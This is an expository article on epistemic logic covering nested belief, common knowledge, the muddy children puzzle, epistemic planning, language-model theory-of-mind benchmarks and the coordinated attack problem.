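# How agents represent the world and each other's beliefs, and keep those representations consistent

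## How an agent's knowledge and beliefs can be represented

In computer science and game theory, an agent is anything that observes, keeps a state and acts on it, such as a processor, a robot, a card player or a language model with tools. An agent acts on its worldview, which is its own picture of the world. When several agents work together, each one's worldview has to include the others. For instance, a program that deletes its copy of a message needs reason to believe that the receiver has the message, and the receiver may need to know that the sender has that reason. A belief about another agent's belief is called a nested belief, and beliefs can be nested to any depth. When two agents' worldviews differ, they can collide or wait for each other indefinitely, even if each acts sensibly given its own worldview.

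The formal study of these matters is epistemic logic. Medieval logicians already worked on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), but the modern subject took shape in the 1950s and got its founding text in 1962, when the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief*. David Lewis, also a philosopher, argued in *Convention* (1969) that social conventions rest on something he named common knowledge: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The economist Robert Aumann gave common knowledge a compact mathematical form in 1976, in a short paper on whether two observers with different information can agree to disagree. Computer scientists came to the subject in the 1980s. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied it to networks of processors, expanding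 a conference paper of 1984, and in 1995 the two of them wrote the standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi. (Logic programming has "world view" as a technical term of its own, for a collection of belief sets.)

### One coin, three representations

A coin lands on a table. Ann sees that it shows heads. Bob, across the room, sees Ann look at the coin but cannot see it himself, and Ann knows this.

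One way to represent what an agent knows is as the set of situations the agent cannot rule out. The agent knows whatever is true in every situation in the set. Suppose a coin shows heads, and Ann has seen it but Bob has not. Ann's set contains only heads, while Bob's contains both heads and tails. Bob does not know that the coin shows heads, but he knows that Ann knows which side is up, because she has seen the coin in both of the situations in his set. The approach is Hintikka's. In a 1969 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he described any attribution of knowledge or belief as dividing possible worlds into those compatible with the attitude and those incompatible with it.

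The situations have to be finer than the state of the coin. Suppose Bob steals a glance at the coin and Ann does not notice. Now both know that it shows heads, but Ann does not know that Bob knows. Two situations cannot express this. It takes at least three:

1. The coin shows heads and Bob has glanced at it. This is the actual situation.
2. The coin shows heads and Bob has not glanced. Ann cannot tell this from situation 1.
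3. The coin shows tails and Bob has not glanced. In situation 2, Bob could not tell that he was not in this one.

The state of the coin is the same in situations 1 and 2, which differ only in what Bob has seen. Representing nested knowledge requires nearly identical situations like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no fixed finite number of situations is enough to represent every pattern of nested knowledge.

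A stored list of sentences is closer to what a machine physically holds. Ann's list might contain "the coin shows heads" and "Bob has not seen the coin", while Bob's might contain "Ann has seen the coin". A database is such a list, and so is a file of notes that a language model keeps for itself. Nested beliefs are stored as more sentences. But a list doesn't automatically include what follows from its sentences. Bob's list includes "Ann knows which side is up" only if someone or something has added it.

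A probability distribution adds weights to the possible situations. If the coin is fair, Bob gives heads a probability of one half and Ann gives it one. Both agents can start from the same distribution, discard the situations their observations exclude, and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one. A set without weights doesn't distinguish likely situations from remote ones. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, Bob's set is the same as for a fair coin, but he should bet differently. Weights also complicate nested beliefs. With the fair coin, Bob's average estimate of the probability Ann gives to heads is one half, although he is certain that she gives it either zero or one.

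### Runs, points and local states

The situations in the coin story were obvious. For a network of machines, we need a way to determine them, and Halpern and Moses derive them from the system's possible behaviour.

A run is one possible complete history of the system, from time 0 onward. A point is a moment in a run, a pair (r, t) of a run and a time. The system itself is the set of all its possible runs, and that set carries the designer's assumptions: if messages can get lost, there are runs in which they do; if clocks never differ by more than a second, there is no run in which they differ by two. At each point every agent has a local state, which is everything it has to go on at that moment. The rule for knowledge is then:

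*At the point (r, t), agent i knows a fact φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ holds at every point (r′, t′) of the system at which i's local state is the same as it is at (r, t).*

Suppose two runs of the coin example differ only in how the coin lands. After Ann looks, her local state differs between the runs, so she knows the outcome. Bob's local state is the same in both, so he doesn't know it. Now suppose the system also includes a third run, in which the coin rolls under a cabinet and Ann looks but sees nothing, while everything appears the same to Bob. Bob no longer knows that Ann knows which side is up, even in the runs where she saw it. Adding a possible run changed what he knows, although his and Ann's local states in the original runs are the same as before. Conversely, if the coin has two heads and the system has no run with tails, Bob knows that the coin shows heads without observing anything.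 Halpern and Moses give the extreme case of a processor whose state is the same at every point of the system. It still knows every fact that holds at all points.

The designer also chooses what counts as the agent's local state. It can be the agent's complete history, consisting of its initial state, every message it has sent or received, and its clock readings if it has a clock, in which case the agent never forgets. It can also be just the current contents of the agent's memory. Different histories may then lead to the same contents, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Halpern and Moses prefer complete histories for proofs of impossibility, because if an agent cannot do something using everything it has observed, having less information would not help.

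This approach ascribes knowledge to an agent from outside. The agent need not be aware of what it knows, compute it or store it. For example, a designer may argue that the sender "knows" the packet has arrived once it receives the acknowledgement, and can therefore discard its copy. The designer is claiming that the packet has arrived in every run in which the sender has received that acknowledgement. The sender itself only checks for the acknowledgement. Knowledge-based programs, which matter for agreement among processors that may fail, turn this style of argument into a way of writing programs. Halpern and Moses do not think theirs is the only correct meaning of "know". They mention an alternative in which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears in a designated part of its storage. This alternative also represents knowledge as a stored list.

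### Logical omniscience and the price of a list

Under this rule, if φ holds at every point compatible with an agent's local state, so does everything that follows logically from φ. The agent therefore knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows, an awkward result called logical omniscience.

Under the rule that an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it considers possible, an eavesdropper who intercepts a very large product of two primes knows its factors, because they are the same in every situation. Yet finding them may be far beyond the eavesdropper's computing power. A security analysis that applied the rule literally would count the secret as lost from the start. Hintikka recognized this difficulty in 1962, noting that a person may know p and fail to see that p entails q.

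Assuming logical omniscience strengthens an impossibility proof, because a task that is impossible for a perfect reasoner is also impossible for any real one. The assumption is a flaw when the goal is to determine what an actual program can do. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, cite distributed systems in which acting optimally may require knowledge that no fast algorithm can compute unless P = NP.

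A stored list avoids the problem because the agent knows only the sentences on its list, so the eavesdropper's list can contain the product without the factors. But the list doesn't explain anything, because the designer has to supply every known sentence before the model exists. A designer who uses runs instead describes the system and then works out what the agents know, sometimes with surprising results. A bare list also doesn't have to obey any laws. Halpern and Pucella show that any finite set of sentences can be exactly what an agent knows in such a model, so an agent may have "the coin shows heads and Ann has seen it" on its list without having "the coin shows heads".

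Several compromises lie in between:

- **Limited inference.** The agent starts from a short list and adds whatever it can derive by a fixed and possibly incomplete set of rules.
- **Algorithmic knowledge.** The agent knows φ if its own algorithm answers "Yes" when queried about φ; it may also answer "No" or "?". This suits the standard model of an attacker in cryptography, who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it holds but cannot break a cipher.
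- **Awareness.** The agent knows φ if φ holds in every situation it considers possible and φ is also on a list of sentences it is aware of.
- **Impossible worlds.** The agent's set may include situations that break the laws of logic, such as one in which the eavesdropper's number has different factors.

In each of these approaches, the modeller has to say where the rules, the algorithm, the awareness list or the impossible worlds come from. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, is more critical of the attempts to rescue possible worlds, arguing that both of Hintikka's replies fail and that a related proposal by Max Cresswell, once repaired, turns back into a list of sentences.

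Recent work instead builds the possible situations from a list of beliefs. In the logic of Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025), each agent has a belief base, a stored list of beliefs about the world or other agents' lists. A situation is possible for an agent if it makes every entry on the agent's list true. The agent explicitly believes the entries on its list and implicitly believes whatever holds in all the situations that satisfy the list. Its implicit beliefs are still logically omniscient, but the agent need not have worked them all out. This seems the most natural arrangement for a machine with a database, since the designer can inspect the list and treat the other implicit beliefs as what the machine could in principle infer.

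Assigning probabilities to statements also takes unlimited reasoning, because the ordinary laws of probability require an agent to give logically equivalent statements the same probability. Halpern and Pucella find that awareness lists do not remove this requirement. Impossible worlds do, but then the probabilities of a statement and its negation may add up to more or less than one.

### Knowledge and belief

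An agent can know only what is true. In symbols, Kᵢφ implies φ. Philosophers and computer scientists treat this axiom as the main difference between knowledge and belief. It holds automatically under the rule for runs, because the actual point is always one of the points at which the agent has its current local state.

The axiom is more demanding than it looks, because the possibility of an unnoticed change is enough to rule out knowledge. Suppose that after Ann has looked away, somebody may turn the coin over without her noticing. Then there is a run in which her local state is the same but the coin shows tails. By the rule, Ann does not know that the coin shows heads, even in the run where nobody touches it. She only believes it, and if somebody does turn the coin over, her belief becomes stale, meaning it was true when she formed it but is now false. Much of what agents act on in practice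 is belief of this kind.

To represent belief, a modeller gives each agent a second set of situations, those the agent considers possible, which need not include the actual one. Ann's set might leave out the runs in which somebody interferes. She then believes whatever holds throughout this narrower set, whether or not it is true. Modellers usually require the set to be non-empty so that an agent's beliefs do not contradict each other. Halpern and Moses take a more general approach. They assign each agent a collection of believed facts at each point, and require only that the collection depend on the agent's history. If everything believed is true at every point of every run, the beliefs qualify as knowledge.

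An agent can assign probability one to something false, so probability one is not the same as knowledge. If Ann gives no weight to interference, she is certain of heads even when the coin shows tails. Probability one and knowledge coincide when there are finitely many situations and each starts with positive probability, as Aumann assumed in 1976.

Two further principles are more contentious. Positive introspection means that an agent that knows a fact knows that it knows it, and negative introspection means that an agent that does not know a fact knows that it does not. Both hold in the model of runs because what an agent knows depends only on its local state, so it knows the same things at every point it cannot tell from the actual one. Logicians call the resulting system S5, and the usual counterpart for belief KD45. For human knowledge, Hintikka rejected negative introspection, and Timothy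 Williamson has argued against positive introspection too, on the ground that people's observations are slightly inexact. These objections are much weaker for a processor with a well-defined state.

### What a group knows

"The group knows that φ" can mean several things, and Halpern and Moses separate them:

- **Dφ, distributed knowledge.** Someone who pooled everything the members know would know φ. Formally, φ holds at every point that no member can tell from the actual one.
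- **Sφ, someone knows.** At least one member knows φ.
- **Eφ, everyone knows.** Each member knows φ.
- **Eᵏφ.** "Everyone knows that", repeated k times, in front of φ. So E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ.
- **Cφ, common knowledge.** Eᵏφ holds for every k, without end.

In the original coin story, before Bob's glance, S holds for "the coin shows heads" but E does not. A group can also have distributed knowledge of a fact that no member knows. Suppose the toss decides which team kicks off, and only Bob knows that heads means the red team. Ann knows the coin shows heads and Bob knows the rule, so they have distributed knowledge that red kicks off, though neither knows it. If either told the other what they know, the listener could work it out.

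Each notion implies the weaker ones:

C ⇒ … ⇒ E³ ⇒ E² ⇒ E ⇒ S ⇒ D ⇒ φ

Whether the levels are distinct depends on the system. When processors have separate memories and communicate over a network, each level is strictly stronger than the one below it, and Halpern and Moses argue that for any two neighbouring levels, some task is possible with the higher but not the lower. If instead all the processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, the levels are equivalent, and anything one processor knows is common knowledge. This condition is strong, and an agent that also has a private memory, or that last read the shared memory an hour ago, does not meet it.

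Common knowledge has three standard definitions. The endless conjunction is the most familiar:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

Common knowledge seems to require infinitely many separate beliefs, which no finite agent can hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Lewis responded by speaking of reasons to believe instead of actual beliefs. People can have reason to believe far more than they ever think through.

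A second definition replaces the infinite list with an equation:

C = E(φ and C)

Common knowledge of φ is a state in which everyone knows both that φ holds and that they are in this state. Because the definition refers to itself, it is an equation to solve, and like x = x², it has more than one solution. A contradiction is one solution, because nobody can know a contradiction and so both sides are false everywhere. Common knowledge is the weakest solution, the one that every other solution implies. Mathematicians call it the greatest fixed point.

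The third definition uses a graph. Each point of the system is a dot, and a line labelled i joins two dots whenever agent i has the same local state at both. Everyone knows φ if φ holds at every dot within one step of the actual one, including the actual one itself. Eᵏφ holds if φ holds at every dot within k steps. φ is common knowledge if it holds at every dot reachable in any finite number of steps, along any agents' lines. In the example of Bob's stolen glance, one step from situation 1 leads no further than situation 2, where the coin still shows heads, so everyone knows that it does. A second step, along Bob's line, leads to situation 3, where the coin shows tails. E² therefore fails, and so does common knowledge, although the coin shows heads and both agents know it. Both can rule out situation 3, but it still counts because Ann cannot rule out that Bob considers it possible.

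For agents with local states, the three definitions are equivalent, so we can use whichever is most convenient. The picture is often the quickest way to show that φ is not common knowledge, because finding one path to a point where φ is false is enough.

Each of these notions has a counterpart for belief. Mutual belief is common knowledge without the guarantee of truth, and it is arguably what Lewis had in mind. He later called his term unfortunate, "since there is no assurance that it will be knowledge". Pooling beliefs differs more from pooling knowledge, because pieces of knowledge are all true and cannot contradict each other, while beliefs can. A group's pooled belief base may therefore be inconsistent even when each member's is consistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas give each entry a numerical strength and add the strengths across the group. The strength of the group's belief in a conclusion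 is how much could be deleted from the pooled base, whichever entries are chosen, without losing that conclusion. Their measure of disagreement is how much the group would have to delete to make the pooled base consistent. These strengths are not probabilities, since they count support and need not sum to a fixed total.

There is also a finite test for common knowledge: if, throughout the system, everyone knows φ whenever φ holds, then φ is common knowledge whenever it holds. Because φ implies Eφ at every point, anyone who knows φ also knows Eφ. This gives E²φ, and repeating the step gives every higher level. For example, let φ be the fact that Ann and Bob are sitting face to face over a coin that shows heads, each watching both the coin and the other. If this can never be so without both of them knowing it, they have common knowledge of it, and neither has had to think about what the other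 thinks. Messages work less well than sitting face to face, and over an unreliable channel no number of them can create common knowledge.

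## What a public announcement tells the muddy children

The muddy children puzzle is the standard example of a message that changes what people can work out even though they all already know it is true. Halpern and Moses take their version from the logician Jon Barwise. Several children have been playing, and some have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head," and then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer simultaneously, and all of this is common knowledge. If k children are muddy, everyone answers "no" the first k − 1 times, and the muddy children answer "yes" the k-th time.

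Suppose there are three children, and that Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. We can write this as MMC, with one letter for each child in that order. There are eight possible situations, and each thing the children hear rules some of them out:

| What the children hear | Situations it rules out | Situations left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 8 |
| The father's announcement | CCC | 7 |
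| Three answers of "no" | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| "Yes" from Alice and Bob, "no" from Carol | MMM, MCM, CMM | 1 |

In MCC, Alice would have seen two clean faces and answered "yes" at once. She did not, so everyone can rule out MCC and, by the same reasoning, the other two situations with one muddy child. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, so she was considering only MMC and CMC. With CMC ruled out, she knows that she is muddy, and Bob likewise knows that he is. Carol still cannot tell MMC from MMM. She learns that she is clean only when the other two say "yes", because if she were muddy, they would both have seen two muddy faces and said "no" again. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which presents a program for checking conversations with language models as they happen, traces the same case with the same counts.

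The result depends on the children answering at the same time. If they answer in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, then Alice's "no" rules out MCC, and Bob can say "yes" in the first round. But he would also have said "yes" in CMC, where he sees no mud at all. Alice therefore cannot tell MMC from CMC, and she never finds out that she is muddy.

### What the father added

The children can't work out whether they are muddy without the father's announcement, even though all three could already see a muddy forehead. If he only asks his question, all eight situations are open, and no child can tell apart the two situations that differ only in that child's own forehead. Every child therefore answers "no" whatever the situation, so the answers rule nothing out and the children know no more when he asks again.

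Halpern and Moses prove this for any number of children. A clean child can never truthfully answer "yes". When k + 1 children are muddy, each muddy child sees k muddy faces and has heard only "no". A clean child sees and hears the same thing when k children are muddy and has to answer "no", so the muddy child has to answer "no" too.

The father's announcement changes what the children know about each other's knowledge. Let m be the fact that at least one child is muddy. Alice cannot tell MMC from CMC, and in CMC Bob could not rule out CCC, where m is false. Everyone knows m, so Em holds, but Alice does not know that Bob knows it, so E²m fails. With k muddy children, it takes k such steps to reach the situation in which everyone is clean, since each step changes one child from muddy to clean. So before the father speaks, Eᵏ⁻¹m holds and Eᵏm does not. His announcement eliminates the all-clean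 situation, so no sequence of steps can reach it, and m becomes common knowledge. The muddy children need less than this. According to Halpern and Moses, Eᵏm is enough for them to prove that they are muddy, while Eᵏ⁻¹m is not.

The father also has to make the announcement in front of everyone. If two or more children are muddy and he tells each child separately without the others noticing, they learn nothing useful. Halpern and Moses use the term "fact publication" for turning something into common knowledge, as when the designers of a network introduce a new communication convention. They contrast it with "fact discovery", in which scattered information comes together, as when an algorithm detects that the processors in a network are all waiting for each other.

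Following the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, they describe two ways a group can come to have common knowledge. One is membership in a community. Licensed drivers share the knowledge of what a red traffic light means, and a designer can likewise build shared facts into processors before they join a network. The other is being present together when a fact is revealed, as the children are, and as Ann and Bob were when they sat face to face over the coin.

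### Announcements as deletions

The father's remark and the children's answers all work the same way, which suggests a general rule: a public announcement of φ removes every situation in which φ was false and leaves the rest unchanged. This is the rule of public announcement logic, the simplest part of dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how events change knowledge.

*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes the surviving situations as those where the announced formula "held", and the past tense matters. With their first round of answers, the children in effect announce that none of them can prove they are muddy. This is true when they say it, but hearing it makes it false, because Alice and Bob can now prove they are muddy. It becomes common knowledge only that the statement was true when the children made it.

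The same work notes that announcements do not let us express anything new in a language without common knowledge, because we can translate any statement about what agents will know after an announcement into one about what they know beforehand. For a plain fact p, "after an announcement of φ, Alice knows p" means the same as "if φ is true, Alice already knows that φ implies p". After hearing the father speak, but before anyone answered, Alice knew that if Bob could not prove he was muddy, she must be muddy herself. When Bob answered "no", she could conclude that she was muddy.

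### Why secrets make the model larger

Deleting worlds cannot represent a secret. Suppose the father whispers to Alice that at least one child is muddy, and Bob and Carol don't notice. Deleting CCC would treat Bob and Carol as if they had heard him, but keeping it would ignore that Alice did, so we need both the model with CCC and the model without it.

Dynamic epistemic logic gets them by giving the action a model of its own. An action model lists the events that might be taking place. It gives each event a precondition, which has to be true for the event to happen, and it records which events each agent considers possible. The whisper needs two events:

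- **Told.** The father tells Alice that someone is muddy. The precondition is that someone is.
- **Not told.** Nothing happens. There is no precondition.

Alice can tell the two apart. When "told" takes place, Bob and Carol believe that "not told" is taking place.

A product update then combines the situations with the events. In *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017), the new situations are all the pairs (w, e) in which w is an old situation and e is an event whose precondition holds in w. An agent at (w, e) considers (v, f) possible if it considered v possible at w and considers f possible when e happens. A public announcement is the special case with a single event.

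For the whisper, "told" can happen in seven of the eight situations and "not told" in all eight, so the update produces 7 + 8 = 15 situations. By the same rule, a second whisper, to Bob, brings the total to 29, and a third, to Carol, brings it to 57. A program can discard situations that no chain of beliefs reaches from the actual one. This cuts the 15 to ten, still more than the original eight. In a smaller example from Aucher and Bolander's *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, two situations become three when one agent secretly learns a fact. The other agent then falsely believes that nobody has learned anything.

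The model with 15 situations also shows why the whisper doesn't help Alice. When the father asks his question and all three children say "no", their answers rule out only the situation that pairs MCC with "told", the one where the whisper would have let Alice work out that she is muddy. Further rounds of "no" rule out nothing else.

Events can change the world as well as people's beliefs about it. In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) model a story from developmental psychology in which Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes out, and Ann may or may not move it to a box. Ann's two possible actions lead to two possible situations. Ann and a child who is watching can tell them apart, but Sally cannot. Children under four who are asked about the story tend to think Sally knows where the marble is now.

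### Planning what others will know

In epistemic planning, a program uses models of actions to search for a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen state of knowledge. In one of Bolander's examples, a father wants a birthday present at home and wrapped without his daughter knowing that he has it. Aucher and Bolander consider the goal of two agents both knowing a fact while neither knows that the other does. The solution is to tell each agent secretly.

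In general, the search for a plan may never end. Bolander and Andersen showed that planning for several agents is only semi-decidable. A program that tries every plan, shortest first, will eventually find one that works if one exists, but no program can always detect that none exists. Their proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem for three agents, with actions that write symbols on the machine's tape.

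Aucher and Bolander proved that planning with two agents remains undecidable even when actions change only beliefs. Their proof stores a number as the length of a chain of situations, which actions make longer or shorter by one. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled a case that was still open by proving that planning for two or more agents is undecidable even if no precondition contains a nested belief and no action changes the world.

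All of these proofs need models that can grow without limit. Truthful public announcements only delete situations, so announcements to three muddy children can leave at most 128 different sets of situations, and a program can check them all. Planning is also decidable if preconditions and effects concern only plain facts, or if there is a single agent that always knows what it does not know. Bolander reports that planning with only public and private announcements is NP-complete, which means a program can always determine whether a plan exists, though probably not quickly in every case.

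### Working out what each agent has seen

*Seen Is Believing* (Hu, 2025), a thesis that builds on joint work with Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky, computes beliefs from what each agent has seen, without storing alternative situations. The planner keeps a single history of what actually happens and a function that picks out the part each agent can see. If an agent cannot see something now, it believes what it remembers from when it last could. This rule is enough to produce Sally's outdated belief that the marble is in the basket. To find out what Sally believes Ann believes, the planner works out Sally's perspective and then Ann's perspective within it.

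This avoids a model that grows with every secret. In Hu's experiments, the planner was more efficient than the best existing epistemic planners and handled a wider range of problems. The thesis also extends the method to group beliefs, including mutual belief.

The method trades completeness for speed, so a planner may miss some conclusions that follow from what an agent has seen. Hu defines several ways of evaluating beliefs, each with a different balance between the two. Any method that uses only what agents have seen seems a poor fit for the muddy children. Alice has never seen her own forehead, so a record of what she has seen contains nothing about it. She learns that she is muddy by eliminating situations, and the designer would have to add that reasoning separately.

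### Can a language model track who believes what?

For stories about who saw what, though, perspectives work very well. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models. Suppose Alice puts an object in a box and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a drawer. Where does Alice think Bob will look for it? The language model first turns the story into a list of simple facts and events. It then constructs Alice's version, in which the object stays in the box because she saw nothing after she left. Finally, it treats Alice's version as the real world and constructs Bob's version inside it. The object is still in the box in that version, so the answer is the box, although Bob will look in the drawer.

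They tested this on 400 questions from the Hi-ToM benchmark, with beliefs nested up to four deep and 15 possible answers to each question. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 got every question about facts right, but only 60% of those about one character's belief about another's belief. Its overall score was 77.75%, which rose to 100% with the perspective method. A smaller open model, Gemma 4, went from 76% to 99.5%. The gain was smaller on FanToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, where GPT-5.4 went from 88% to 97.5%. Many of the remaining errors on FanToM came from assuming that someone who arrived late had heard what was said earlier.

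The method used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question, compared with 600 for ordinary reasoning. It also relied on the benchmarks' rules about what each person can observe, such as the rule that people in a room see what happens there. Outside a benchmark, an agent would often have to guess who can observe what.

A model can also answer a question correctly while being wrong about what people believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. In the paper's benchmark, a model therefore reads a short story and lists what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a separate task, the model labels a given list of beliefs by depth of nesting,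 truth, who has access to the information, and four other properties. The benchmark contains 895 stories and 22,343 labelled beliefs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at listing beliefs, with an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100, which penalizes both missing and extra beliefs. The best overall labelling accuracy was 86%, but the ten models' accuracy at labelling who has access to the information ranged from 56% to 75%. Deeper nesting was not consistently harder. Overall labelling accuracy was 72% for characters' beliefs about the world and 75% for beliefs about other beliefs. The models seem to have less trouble with nesting than with keeping track of who knows what.

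The scores for listing beliefs are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, although its lists had scored only 73 against lists written by people. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a Llama model, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the ranking hardly changed. The models ranked differently on ordinary questions about the same stories. For example, Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and ninth at answering questions.

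Neither of these tests requires the muddy children's reasoning by elimination. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested this reasoning directly on nine models. Each model played one of ten children, or one of ten characters in a story with the same logic, such as gymnasts who know everyone's result but their own. The question always came in the round when the character first had enough information to answer "yes" or "no".

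In the standard puzzle there is a shortcut. If the father announces that at least q children are muddy and k actually are, the muddy ones know in round k − q + 1 and the clean ones a round later. To take the shortcut away, Gabay and colleagues also let each character see only a random selection of the others. Four of the models had nearly perfect F1 scores (here out of 1) on the standard version, and all four did much worse on the random one:

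| Model | Classic stories, standard | Classic stories, random views | New stories, standard | New stories, random views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

The other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were close to chance even on the standard muddy children. This may be partly because they were told to give the answer on the first line and explain it afterward, which puts a model at a disadvantage unless it reasons before it starts to write. All nine models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

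The random version has only 56 possible situations after the announcement, which was always that at least eight of the ten were muddy, or the equivalent in another story. The number of possibilities therefore doesn't explain why the puzzle is hard. A short program can solve it by deleting situations after each round, as with Alice, Bob and Carol, and Gabay and colleagues computed the correct answers this way. They conclude that the models mostly recognize a familiar type of puzzle and apply its known solution. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. With random views, it did worse on the famous stories than on the new ones, perhaps because the famous ones prompted it to use the standard solution.

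## Why two generals cannot agree by unreliable messenger

The muddy children's father can speak to all of them at once, but processors on a network can only send messages, which may get lost. In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray posed this difficulty as a military puzzle, the coordinated attack problem.

In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are on hills overlooking a valley held by the enemy. If both attack at the same time they will win, but the enemy will defeat either one alone. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The messenger normally takes an hour to cross, but he may get lost in the dark or be captured. On this night he gets through every time. How long do the generals need to agree on an attack?

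Two generals who can communicate only by unreliable messenger can never agree to attack together. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. A does not know that the message arrived, so A will not attack yet. B realizes this and sends a confirmation. A receives it, but B does not know that it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, and so on without end.

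Perhaps some cleverer exchange would work. To rule this out, suppose a protocol, meaning a fixed rule for what each general sends and when each attacks, never lets one general attack alone. We can show by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough for an attack:

1. With no delivered messages, B has not heard of any plan, so there is no attack.
2. Suppose k delivered messages are not enough, but k + 1 are. Whoever sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had not.
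3. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the receiver must then attack even without the last message. So k messages were enough after all, which is a contradiction.

### Attacking together requires common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of what the generals know. They first show that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. The proof uses the induction rule, a more general form of the finite test for common knowledge:

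*If φ ⇒ E(φ and ψ) holds at every point of the system, then so does φ ⇒ Cψ.*

Let φ be "both generals are attacking", and suppose each general's local state determines what he does. If A is attacking, he is also attacking at every point where his local state is the same. Under the protocol, neither general ever attacks alone, so B is attacking at all those points too. A therefore knows φ, and by the same argument so does B. So φ ⇒ Eφ, and the rule, with φ in place of ψ, gives φ ⇒ Cφ.

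Messages cannot give the generals common knowledge. After k deliveries they have Eᵏ of "A wants to attack", so they can reach any finite level. But unlike the muddy children, they need more than any finite level to agree.

Halpern and Moses then prove that this holds for every fact and every protocol when delivery is not guaranteed. Delivery is not guaranteed, in their sense, if it is always possible that nobody will receive another message, and if an agent that has received no messages for a while considers it possible that nobody else has either. In Theorem 5, they compare an ordinary run with a silent one that has the same starting conditions and clock readings but in which no message arrives before time t. They prove that a fact is common knowledge at time t in the ordinary run if and only if it is in the silent one.

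The proof relies on the fact that when φ is common knowledge, each member of the group knows that it is. So if even one member has the same local state at two points, φ is common knowledge at both or at neither. If several messages arrive before time t in some run, and B receives the last of them, A cannot tell this run from one in which B never gets that message. The same facts are therefore common knowledge at time t in both runs. Repeating this step for each remaining message shows that the same facts are common knowledge at time t as in the silent run.

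In the silent run the generals do not attack, so they have no common knowledge of an attack. By the theorem, they do not have it in any other run either, so they never attack. The theorem still allows common knowledge that needs no messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that the infinitely many levels in the definition of common knowledge cannot be the reason the generals fail to reach it. If each agent has only finitely many possible local states, common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough k, and the generals still cannot reach it.

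### Reliable messengers are not enough

Suppose every messenger gets through but may take arbitrarily long. A general who has heard nothing still cannot tell whether the other has received the last message. The proof of Theorem 5 relies only on this uncertainty, so the same conclusion holds here, as Theorem 7 states.

Even a strict limit on delivery time may not help. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, processor R2 sends a message m to processor D2. It is common knowledge that m arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. The message does not include the time R2 sent it. Suppose ε is one second and R2 sends m at noon.

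- At 12:00:01, R2 knows that D2 has the message.
- D2 needs longer to be sure that R2 knows this. If the message arrived immediately, R2 sent it at the moment D2 received it, and R2 needs another second to be sure of its arrival. So D2 has to wait one second after receiving it.
- R2 cannot rule out that D2 received the message at 12:00:01 and is waiting until 12:00:02. Only then does R2 know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has it.

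Each additional "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε, which is one second here. If R2 sends the message at time t, a statement with k repetitions of the phrase first becomes true at t + kε. Common knowledge requires k repetitions for every k, so R2 and D2 never reach it.

The graph of points gives the same answer. R2 sent the message at 12:00:00 and cannot rule out that it arrived at 12:00:01. If it did, D2 could not rule out that R2 sent it at 12:00:01. If R2 had sent it then, it might have arrived at 12:00:02, and so on. At 12:00:10, eleven of these one-second shifts lead to a run in which R2 has not yet sent the message. The size of ε makes no difference. Fagin and colleagues note that common knowledge cannot be attained even if the message always arrives within a nanosecond.

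Uncertainty about the delay, rather than the delay itself, prevents common knowledge. If the message always took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge at 12:00:01 that R2 had sent it. The same is true if R2 and D2 share a clock and the message includes the time of sending, because at 12:00:01 both know that the message must have arrived. A shared clock is not enough without the timestamp, because in the chain of one-second shifts, both processors may have perfect clocks, but D2 still does not know when R2 sent the message.

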